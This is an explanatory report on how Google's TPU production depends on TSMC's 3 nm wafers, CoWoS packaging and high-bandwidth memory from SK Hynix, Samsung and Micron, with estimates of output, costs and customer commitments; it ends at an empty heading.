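# How Google's TPUs depend on TSMC, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

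## How is a TPU made, and which companies make its parts?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying large grids of numbers, and the central part of a TPU is a block of circuits that does this multiplication. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the block reads data once and passes it through thousands of small arithmetic units in turn, so it doesn't have to keep going back to memory. Google began the programme more than a decade ago for voice recognition and translation. TPUs now run its Gemini models as well as Search, Photos and Maps.

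Google has no factory that can make TPUs. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the processor. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. Broadcom and MediaTek help Google with design and purchasing.

### Who uses TPUs

Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers for years, and it now also places them in customers' own data centres. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Meta recently became a customer.

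The best-documented outside customer is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027, most of it in the United States. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw.) Broadcom put the amount at roughly 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, on top of 1 gigawatt during 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five gigawatts. The two figures may be compatible, since heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* treats the 3.5 gigawatts as only part of the total, but only Broadcom's figure is supported by a supplier's filing.

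Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, even if it uses less capacity than that, according to the amended version of its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic filed the original on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. The sum is the minimum under a hosting contract, so it covers more than chips. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that it averages about $16.5 billion a year and notes that Google earns the money only as it delivers the capacity. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further TPU computing for 2028 to 2031.

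A shortage of TPUs would therefore slow at least two of the leading AI developers, Google and its customer Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD. This protects it more against trouble at Google than against trouble at TSMC, because TSMC makes the processor silicon for those chips too.

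### From design to finished chip

Google's engineers decide what the chip should do. The eighth generation, which Google announced in April 2026, has two chips: TPU 8t for training models and TPU 8i mainly for inference (running models once they are trained). For example, the engineers sized the 8i's fast on-chip memory to suit the KV cache, a model's stored record of the text it has already processed, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. A partner then turns the architecture into a physical layout, placing every circuit and wire according to the rules of TSMC's process. Broadcom has long done this work. It reportedly did so again for the 8t, while MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, led the work on the 8i, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

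**Fabrication.** TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Its machines project a pattern onto the wafer with light, etch it, add material, and repeat the cycle for each layer. Each finished rectangle of circuitry is called a die. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a node. Node names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means denser and more efficient transistors. TSMC calls its 3 nm family N3.

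The research group Epoch AI estimates that one wafer gives dozens of usable dies for AI chips. It puts the yield, the share of dies that work, at 50–85% for advanced nodes, with large dies at the lower end because they are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects are scattered at random, and a die of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*AD*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Under this model, doubling the area of a die with a 70% yield would lower its yield to 49%. Chip designers often split a large processor into several dies to improve yield, and because a standard lithography machine can expose only about 26 by 33 mm at a time.

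**Testing and cutting.** Before a saw separates the dies, fine probes touch each one to test its circuits. The test keeps bad dies out of the expensive steps that follow. Without it, if 70% of dies worked, only about half of two-die packages would work.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different factories. Memory makers grind down dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stack eight or more of them, and connect the layers with vertical metal channels through the silicon. In Epoch AI's model, each stack takes up an area of 11 by 11 mm.

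These stacks have to sit within millimetres of the processor because they send it so much data over so many wires. Google's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 128 MB of on-chip memory for the 8t and 216 GB of HBM, about 1,700 times as much. Almost all of a large model must therefore stay in HBM and stream into the processor as it works. The 8t can read 6,528 GB per second from HBM, so reading all 216 GB once takes about 33 milliseconds. A stack of HBM3E, the type in this chip, sends data over 1,024 wires at once. At 8.5 gigabits per second on each wire, a stack delivers 1,088 GB per second, and six stacks deliver exactly Google's figure. Six stacks of 36 GB also make 216 GB, so the 8t very probably has six stacks, with more than 6,000 data wires between them and the processor. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many wires into so small a space, and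 over a longer path each bit would take more energy to send and the signal would degrade.

**Packaging.** TSMC solves the wiring problem with an interposer, a thin layer that carries very fine wires under the processor dies and HBM stacks. Its process is called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), after the order of the steps. TSMC first mounts the dies and stacks on a wafer of interposers, joining them through thousands of tiny solder bumps. It then cuts the wafer into separate units and attaches each to a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects the fine wiring to the coarser contacts of a circuit board. Because interposers are made on wafers, the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers too.

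The parts do not come apart again. If a joint fails or the assembly warps, TSMC must usually discard the whole unit, including dies that passed their tests and memory that worked. Epoch AI builds this loss into its estimates:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies and each chip takes two. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, the wafer supplies about 20 finished chips instead of 30. Only the packaging failures increase the amount of HBM needed, because each one wastes a full set. Epoch AI assumes packaging yields of 95–99% for the version of CoWoS used in TPUs, so about 10,000 to 53,000 packages would fail for every million good ones.

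**Final test and delivery.** The packages that survive go through final electrical tests and then onto circuit boards. Google puts four 8i chips on a tray, and up to 9,600 8t chips in a "superpod", a group that works as a single machine. Both chips need liquid cooling. Customers can use the TPUs only once the racks, network and power are also in place.

### How long production takes

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafers about ten weeks before a chip ships (range eight to fourteen). It also assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment, by which time the HBM must have arrived. Epoch AI applies these assumptions to the whole industry and did not measure them on TPUs. Its more detailed breakdown is for an Nvidia processor, which spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests.

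An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the fabrication of the processor dies about 16 weeks before shipment. This may differ from the ten-week figure partly because of where the count begins. Epoch AI compares the ten-week figure with TSMC's revenue from wafers already shipped, so the count starts when the wafer is complete and leaves out the wafer's time in the factory. An order for more TPUs therefore takes considerably longer than ten weeks to fill, even when every supplier has room for it. If memory arrives late, working processor dies are held up until it comes.

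### The recent generations

Google publishes the memory capacity of its TPUs but little about how they are made, so much of the table below comes from outside estimates and press reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

| TPU | Process node | Processor dies | HBM type | HBM capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v6e (Trillium) | 5 nm (Epoch AI) | – | – | 32 GB (derived) |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 3 nm (Epoch AI) | at least 2 | HBM3E | 192 GB |
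| 8t | 2 nm (press report, unconfirmed) | – | HBM3E (press reports) | 216 GB |
| 8i | 2 nm (press report, unconfirmed) | at least 2, counting a separate chiplet | HBM3E (press reports) | 288 GB |

The memory capacities for the 8t and 8i come from Google. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* gives 192 GB for Ironwood. A sample report on Google's developer site gives the same figure, identifies the memory as HBM3E and says the capacity is six times that of Trillium (v6e), which implies 32 GB for the v6e. The die counts are minimums based on Gupta and Mugazambi, who mention "core dies" in both Ironwood and the 8i and a further chiplet (a smaller companion die) in the 8i.

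The entry with the weakest support is the eighth generation's process node. heise online writes that TSMC "apparently" makes at least the compute dies at 2 nm, and Gupta and Mugazambi don't name a process. The memory type is better supported, since Tom's Hardware also lists HBM3E. It interprets Google's choice not to use the newer HBM4 as deliberately giving up performance for lower cost and better yield.

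In November 2026 Google added two systems that reuse this silicon. According to Tom's Hardware, TPU 8tx pairs the 8t chip with a different host processor, and TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips on one package. An 8i Max therefore uses twice the processor silicon of an 8i, which matters when counting TPUs. Google Cloud lists all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" and Ironwood and Trillium as generally available.

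### Who contracts with whom

Broadcom has traditionally ordered wafers and packaging from TSMC, bought the HBM and sold Google the finished chips at a markup. Unfinished TPUs therefore do not appear in Google's accounts, so Epoch AI estimates TPU revenue from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracts 40% for networking chips and assigns 85% of the rest to TPUs, which gives about $5.5 billion for the quarter. The 85% is Epoch AI's assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

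In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement with Google to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and a second one to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks up to 2031, as quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Anthropic, Google's largest known TPU customer, has also signed five-year leases directly with Broadcom for equipment that provides TPU computing. The total rent is about $161.2 billion before interest, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese news report on the prospectus. Forlini, writing about the same document, gives $125.2 billion for the five-year leases behind Anthropic's plan to set up its own data centres. The two figures may cover different sets of leases.

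MediaTek's arrival gives Google a second firm that can take a TPU from architecture to finished product. Google can now make MediaTek and Broadcom compete on price, and it can develop two chips at the same time. According to ServeTheHome, the eighth generation is the first in which Google released both kinds in one year instead of alternating between them. Google has also reportedly begun to buy some HBM itself, taking over more of the purchasing from Broadcom. It still depends on TSMC for manufacturing, because MediaTek owns no chip factories and, like Broadcom, orders its advanced processors from TSMC.

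## How many TPUs can TSMC's wafers and packaging lines support?

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so outside estimates rest on figures from industry analysts and the trade press. Epoch AI has collected them for the end of each year:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, low estimate (wafers per month) | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 | 75,000 |
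| 2026 (projected) | 90,000 | 110,000 |

The midpoint rises almost sevenfold in three years. The figures are the monthly rates TSMC had reached by each December, so multiplying one by twelve would overstate that year's output. Epoch AI assumes steady growth between the year-end figures and adds up the months, which gives roughly 640,000 wafers for 2025. It estimates that TPUs used about 81,000 of them (13%) and Nvidia about 377,000 (59%).

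### How Epoch AI counts packaging wafers

Epoch AI converts its estimates of chip numbers into packaging wafers with a formula like the one for processor wafers, but without the die yield:

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The estimate of packages per wafer starts with the layout of each chip's dies and HBM stacks. This layout gives the approximate size of the interposer beneath them, which determines how many interposers fit on a wafer. Larger packages therefore use more capacity even if the number of chips stays the same.

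Ironwood's 192 GB of memory probably takes eight stacks of 24 GB, which cover 968 mm² at Epoch AI's standard size. Two processor dies of the largest size a lithography machine can expose would add 1,716 mm². A wafer is about 70,700 mm², so at most 26 such packages would fit, and fewer in practice because the round edge wastes space. Google has not published the size of Ironwood's dies, and smaller dies would let more packages fit. With 20 to 25 packages per wafer and a 97% yield, a million Ironwoods would need about 41,000 to 52,000 CoWoS wafers.

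The same assumptions give a rough ceiling for 2026. If capacity grows steadily to the projected year-end level, TSMC will package about a million wafers during the year. A 13% share would be 130,000 wafers, enough for 2.5 to 3.2 million Ironwoods. Google could exceed that with a larger share, smaller chips or packaging from other companies.

JPMorgan estimates 96,000 wafers for 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000. But JPMorgan's figure is for Broadcom, which also designs chips for other customers, such as Meta. JPMorgan has not published its method, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Two other estimates that Epoch AI cites, from Global Semi Research and SemiWiki, are close to its own. Epoch AI's figure may still be somewhat low because it doesn't count unfinished TPUs and parts held by Google's suppliers.

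### From a packaging shortage to a wafer shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded supply quickly, and the four companies' share fell to 84% by the fourth quarter. The remaining 16% may include chips from designers Epoch AI does not track, unused capacity and errors in its model. Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its quarterly figures.

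The easing may have helped Google more than Nvidia. TPUs use CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, with a one-piece silicon interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a larger interposer. Epoch AI cites industry reports that inventory of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

Wafers were a much smaller problem in 2025, when the four designers used only about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. A separate Epoch AI estimate gives about 12% of wafers and more than 90% of CoWoS. It compares the year's chips with supply from an earlier period, when supply was smaller, which explains at least part of the difference. On either estimate, AI companies could have taken many more wafers from phone and computer makers if TSMC had been able to package the chips.

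That changed in 2026, when the main AI chips moved to N3 at about the same time, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Google moved early and already had Ironwood in production on N3 in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed, and AMD uses N3 for the MI350X and parts of its successor. The processors and network switches used alongside AI chips are also moving to N3.

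Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10%, because that figure includes 5 nm wafers in the total and counts only the four designers' AI chips. Even so, AI companies now have far fewer wafers left to take from other customers.

TSMC cannot add N3 (3 nm) capacity quickly because it lacks cleanroom space, the filtered factory area that chipmaking machines need, and must build more before it can install equipment. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for two years. They also expected its N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and moving some production steps to other factories. The first additional 3 nm factory should start volume production in the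 first half of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a partial transcript of TSMC's October earnings call.

### How many TPUs an N3 wafer yields

Chiam and colleagues calculate what would happen if phone makers gave up some of the 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026. If 5% of those wafers went to AI chips, TSMC could make about 0.3 million more Ironwoods. If 25% did, it could make about 1.5 million more. The larger case is the better guide because rounding affects it less:

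25% of 437,000 = 109,250 wafers

1,500,000 TPUs ÷ 109,250 wafers ≈ 14 TPUs per wafer

Three million Ironwoods would then need about 220,000 N3 wafers. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's N3 output by dividing the company's 3 nm revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, which gives about 1.28 million wafers for 2025. The TPUs would take about 17% of that. SemiAnalysis counts about 1.19 million N3 wafers for 2025, which would raise the share to 18%.

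The calculation has several gaps:

- TSMC's N3 output is growing. At the rate of late 2025, about 400,000 wafers a quarter, the share would be 14%.
- Some TPUs don't use N3. Epoch AI estimated that about 131,000 of the 441,000 TPUs shipped in the first quarter of 2026 were the 5 nm v6e.
- The eighth generation may yield a different number of chips per wafer. Chiam and colleagues expect it to stay on N3, which conflicts with the press report that TSMC makes it at 2 nm.
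- The host processors and network chips in a TPU system also need advanced wafers.
- Each extra TPU needs packaging and memory too.

The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power. The 109,250 wafers would make about 1.5 million Ironwoods or 0.7 million Nvidia Rubins, but an Ironwood and a Rubin do different amounts of work.

It is unclear how many phone wafers will become available. Chiam and colleagues expected higher memory prices to reduce phone sales, but 张 reports that TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. That figure covers every node, so it is weak evidence about N3 alone.

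### Testing the production targets

Google reportedly cut its 2026 production target from 4 million TPUs to 3 million, but the origin of this widely repeated claim is unclear, so it is weak evidence unless other sources support it. JPMorgan has estimated 3.7 million TPUs for 2026. A newer forecast from the brokerage GF Securities is 4.5 million in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*). If each chip used as much N3 silicon as an Ironwood, the 2027 total would require about 640,000 wafers, half of TSMC's N3 output in 2025.

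Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, an Epoch AI estimate by You. That implies about 485,000 in the second quarter. Adding Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 441,000 for the first gives about 1.7 million in nine months. As a check on the annual figures, the table below shows how many TPUs Broadcom alone would have to ship in the fourth quarter to reach each one.

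| 2026 total | Needed in the fourth quarter | Compared with the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million (reported lower target) | 1.3 million | 1.6 times |
| 3.7 million (JPMorgan) | 2.0 million | 2.5 times |
| 4.0 million (reported original target) | 2.3 million | 2.8 times |
| 4.5 million (GF Securities) | 2.8 million | 3.5 times |

Reaching three million would require about the same growth as in the previous quarter. The higher totals look difficult to reach with Broadcom's TPUs alone, but they may include TPUs that Google makes with MediaTek, which You's estimate leaves out. The nine-month total is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90% range for the first quarter alone is 261,000 to 628,000.

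The forecasts may also measure different things. GF Securities gives 2.85 million TPUs for 2025, or about 710,000 a quarter on average, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for early 2026, even though production was supposedly growing. One series might include chips when TSMC makes them and another when Broadcom sells them, and the two-chip 8i Max could count as one TPU or two. The GF Securities forecast is therefore a better guide to growth than to absolute volume. It implies that volume will rise by 58% in 2026 and nearly double in 2027.

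The evidence makes 3 million TPUs plausible for 2026, which is within the rough packaging ceiling of 2.5 to 3.2 million, but it cannot show that Google ever cut a target. Google would need about 19–23% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to make 4.5 million Ironwoods.

The brokerage Fubon expects 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), which labels the story a rumour. Each TPU would contain four compute dies, so the amount of silicon would grow more than the number of TPUs. Fubon doubts that TSMC alone could supply them.

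### Does packaging still limit production?

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that CoWoS capacity was tight but easing, and that wafers were the main bottleneck. They argued that TSMC was planning CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafer shortage because it would gain little from packaging lines with no wafers to process. TSMC could also send some packaging work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor.

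Later statements suggest the opposite. In July, chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's competing packaging process, EMIB-T, which he welcomed because customers who package chips elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. Testing equipment was also in short supply. The same month, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026), in the trade newspaper DigiTimes, reported that both advanced wafers and CoWoS were tight. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS, 3 nm and 2 nm capacity were all still short.

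The later evidence is stronger on this point, particularly Wei's statement, because TSMC knows its own orders. That evidence does not show that the March analysis was wrong about wafers. If TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match its wafer supply, a surge in demand will use up both at about the same time. Google would then gain little from extra capacity in only one.

### TSMC's plans for 2027

On 15 October 2026 TSMC said it saw no sign of weakening demand. It had sent teams to check electricity supply and construction at American data centres, and had reviewed its customers' finances. Demand still exceeded supply after these checks, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean news report.

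TSMC makes these checks because it does not take customers' forecasts at face value. Wei said in July that each customer gives an honest number, but that their total is not accurate. TSMC therefore estimates demand itself and builds capacity to match. If its estimate is too low, customers cannot get all the chips they want, even when they have the money and the data centres ready.

Press accounts of the October call differ on 2027. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter than in 2026. The Chinese report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) quotes Wei as saying that the gap remains large but that he cannot tell whether it will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests. Neither account suggests that the shortage will end in 2027.

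TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending plan at $60 billion to $64 billion, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it had planned in January. It plans to spend 70–80% on advanced manufacturing processes and 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei attributed part of the increase to higher equipment prices, so not all of it will buy extra capacity. For 2027, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. Most of this spending will increase chip output only in later years.

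N2, TSMC's 2 nm family, is one source of nearer-term relief because products that move to it free N3 wafers for others. TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Chiam and colleagues already expect many phone chips to move to N2, partly because N3 is so hard to get.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

TSMC does not publish how much capacity each customer receives. In July, Wei said in general terms that TSMC works with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other AI processors. According to Chiam and colleagues, AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics customers. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so TSMC earns more from each, and AI accounts for most of TSMC's growth.

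Nvidia and Apple were still the largest individual customers for advanced wafers and packaging, according to Chen's supply-chain sources in September. Amazon had recently obtained more 3 nm capacity for its own AI chips. Epoch AI's packaging estimates suggest that Google has had trouble keeping pace with Nvidia. TPUs used about 59% more CoWoS wafers in 2025 than in 2024, but their share of CoWoS supply fell from roughly 15% to 13%, while Nvidia's rose from 53% to 59%.

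Google also depends on Broadcom, which supplies chips for other companies as well as TPUs. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could "ship significantly more" AI chips than it had forecast (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan said the forecast was cautious because supply was uncertain and customers' data centres might not be ready in time.

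## How does the supply of memory limit TPU output?

TSMC cannot package a TPU until its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrives, so a memory shortage can hold up production even when wafers and packaging lines are available. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reported that all three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, were effectively sold out and that the shortage would likely last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines inside them.

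### Why HBM is hard to expand

An HBM stack contains eight or twelve DRAM dies, and a single bad die or failed bond can ruin it. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 89% of twelve-layer stacks will. Memory makers test the dies before stacking them, but they can't test a bond until they have made it.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. The vertical channels take up space on every die, and a failed stack wastes the working dies in it. They expected the ratio to approach four as the industry moved to HBM4 in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. At a ratio of four, a memory factory gets 25% less HBM from the same wafers than at a ratio of three.

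By their estimate, 27,690 million gigabits (about 3.5 billion gigabytes) is about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. Total HBM demand is therefore about 4.4 billion gigabytes, or roughly 9% of DRAM demand. Because HBM uses three times as much silicon per bit, it needs more than a fifth of DRAM wafers.

HBM used to earn higher margins than other memory, which gave manufacturers a reason to convert their lines to it. As they did, ordinary DRAM became scarce and its price soared. By March 2026, margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or even above those on existing HBM contracts, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expected customers to have to pay more for extra HBM, and thought this would become clearer when prices for 2027 were settled. The pressure on prices has continued. In September, TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026) forecast that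 contract prices for server DRAM would rise by about 270% in 2026.

Weak sales of phones and computers could free some wafers for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in consumer shipments would release about 11,076 million gigabits of DRAM. At three bits of DRAM for each bit of HBM, the same wafers could make about 460 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 2.4 million Ironwoods, but memory makers would also need the equipment to stack and test it. Chiam and colleagues thought the makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%, and that growing demand for server memory would more than offset it.

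### Who gets the HBM

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, based on statements by Micron. Goldman Sachs estimates $36 billion for 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 66% of the supply in 2024 and 90% in 2025, reaching 97% in the fourth quarter. The quarterly figure is less certain than the annual ones because it depends heavily on how Epoch AI interprets Nvidia's inventory.

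Part of the change came from US export controls on HBM, which took effect in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled memory beforehand. Samsung alone may have shipped them 7 million stacks that month, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI cites. The controls then sharply reduced Chinese purchases, which left more HBM for American chip designers.

Most of the extra supply went to Nvidia. It spent about $24.3 billion on HBM in 2025, up from $8.4 billion, and its share of the market rose from 46% to 69%. Google took about 8%, or roughly $2.8 billion, though the market research firm TrendForce estimates 9%. Epoch AI's figure for Google may be too low because it leaves out HBM that Google's partners bought in advance and had not yet packaged.

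SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* projects that Nvidia will remain the largest buyer of HBM in 2027, with Broadcom next as TPU volumes grow. Nvidia's size also seems to get it lower prices. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30 percent of hyperscaler spending this year* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than the large cloud companies do. That claim covers DRAM in general, so it doesn't show how much Google and Nvidia each pay for HBM.

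### Which companies supply TPU memory

SK Hynix is the only memory supplier that the available reports link to a particular TPU. It was supplying HBM3E for Ironwood in late 2025, according to Republic World (2025), which relays a Korea Herald report. Industry observers in that report expected SK Hynix to supply twelve-layer HBM3E for a successor called "7e". Google did not use that name for the chips it announced in 2026, but twelve-layer stacks would be consistent with the 8t, which probably has six stacks of 36 GB.

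| Supplier | Reported role in TPUs | Progress on HBM4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | HBM3E for Ironwood; has offered Google custom HBM for future TPUs | Ahead of Micron |
| Samsung | Seeking work on future TPUs through Broadcom | Ahead of Micron |
| Micron | No specific TPU reported | Behind both |

The last column gives Chiam and colleagues' assessment of the companies' progress towards the speed that customers such as Nvidia want, about 11 gigabits per second on each wire. It does not show which companies have qualified to supply Google. An analyst at Korea Investment & Securities, quoted by Republic World, expected both SK Hynix and Samsung to benefit from Google's growing purchases, but that is weak evidence about how Google divides its orders.

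Google's current TPUs reportedly use HBM3E, so Google does not have to compete for the fastest HBM4 to make them. The move to HBM4 still affects them, because both types use the same DRAM wafers. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to shift from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of 2026. Google would then have to compete for HBM3E from production lines that suppliers want to convert to HBM4, although HBM3E may become easier to get as Nvidia moves to HBM4.

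### How much memory a TPU fleet needs

A fleet's total HBM is the number of chips multiplied by the HBM on each chip. The table is based on an assumed capacity of 3 GB per DRAM die, which matches both a 24 GB eight-layer stack and a 36 GB twelve-layer stack.

| One million chips | HBM per chip | Total HBM | DRAM dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (v7) | 192 GB | 192 million GB | 64 million |
| 8t | 216 GB | 216 million GB | 72 million |
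| 8i | 288 GB | 288 million GB | 96 million |

Replacing a million Ironwoods with a million 8i chips would therefore take 50% more memory. With a 97% packaging yield, Google's suppliers would need about 198 million GB for the Ironwoods and 297 million GB for the 8i chips, including the memory lost in packaging.

Three million Ironwoods would use 576 million GB, about 13% of the 2026 HBM demand implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures. Three million 8i chips would use 864 million GB, or about 20%, as much as 4.5 million Ironwoods. It is therefore hard to estimate memory demand from a forecast of TPU numbers that doesn't include the mix of chips. The mix matters even more with the 8i Max, because one package will hold 576 GB, three times as much as an Ironwood, if both of its 8i chips keep their full memory.

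Epoch AI uses a price of $12–15 per gigabyte for HBM2E, an older type of HBM. At that price, the memory for a million 8i chips would cost roughly $3.5 billion to $4.3 billion before packaging losses, more than Google's estimated spending on HBM in all of 2025. Actual prices depend on the type of memory and the contract.

### How much of the cost is memory

Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The 63% figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if memory costs were at one end of Epoch AI's range and all other costs were at the opposite end. It covers only what goes into the chip package and its immediate supporting parts. It also mostly reflects Nvidia's spending, which was 77% of the component spending by the four chip designers it covers that quarter.

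Nikhil Cherian, who oversees supply chain infrastructure at Google, spoke about memory shortages at SEMICON Taiwan in September 2026. The event listing, *Squeezing the Silicon*, gives a higher figure for a whole AI server, with HBM and advanced DRAM together making up more than 75% of the hardware cost. This includes the memory attached to the server's ordinary processors as well as the HBM beside the AI chips. The listing does not give a figure for TPU servers alone.

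Rising memory prices can explain much of the difference between the server's memory share and the chip's, even though the server's many non-memory parts might be expected to lower its share. If memory is 63% of a product's cost and its price doubles while other costs stay the same, the share rises to 77%.

In February 2026, MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, put memory at 50% of the cost of custom AI chips, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek CEO Flags Memory as One of XPU Bottlenecks* (2026). His figure may include costs that Epoch AI leaves out, so it does not show that memory became cheaper after 2025.

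Cloud companies' total capital spending also includes buildings and power equipment. TrendForce expects DRAM and flash storage to account for 47% of this total in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the Tom's Hardware article gives 30%, apparently for 2026. The 2027 forecast looks high because, if memory made up 75% of server costs, servers would have to account for about 91% of all capital spending. Flash storage and further price rises could lower that 91%.

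### Buying HBM directly

In November 2026 a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *谷歌将绕过博通直接采购HBM 降成本需求或将压制内存厂商利润* (2026), said that Google was moving to buy the memory for its TPUs directly instead of through Broadcom. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that the new arrangement could save Google about $50 billion over the life of its TPU products, including savings on design companies' fees and on the middleman in HBM purchases. That is about 18 times Google's estimated HBM spending in 2025, so Bernstein must be assuming much larger volumes, higher prices or both.

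Amazon already buys HBM directly to reduce its costs, according to SemiAnalysis. If Google did the same, memory makers could also distinguish its orders from the rest of Broadcom's. Buying directly would not by itself increase the supply of HBM, so Google could obtain more TPUs this way only by outbidding other customers, committing to purchases earlier or helping to pay for new factories.

Memory suppliers have more bargaining power than buyers while the shortage lasts. However, some long-term contracts already cap prices, and an industry source quoted by Eastmoney expects buyers to gain power over time. SK Hynix has offered to develop custom HBM with Google, which could weaken Google's position. Each HBM4 stack sits on a logic die that a memory maker can adapt to a customer's processor. This may improve efficiency but would make it harder for Google to switch suppliers.

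Direct purchasing would also complicate outside estimates of TPU production. Epoch AI infers production from Broadcom's revenue, and Broadcom would receive less for each TPU if Google supplied the memory. Without an adjustment, the estimate would show a fall in TPU output that had not happened.

### Alphabet's purchase commitments

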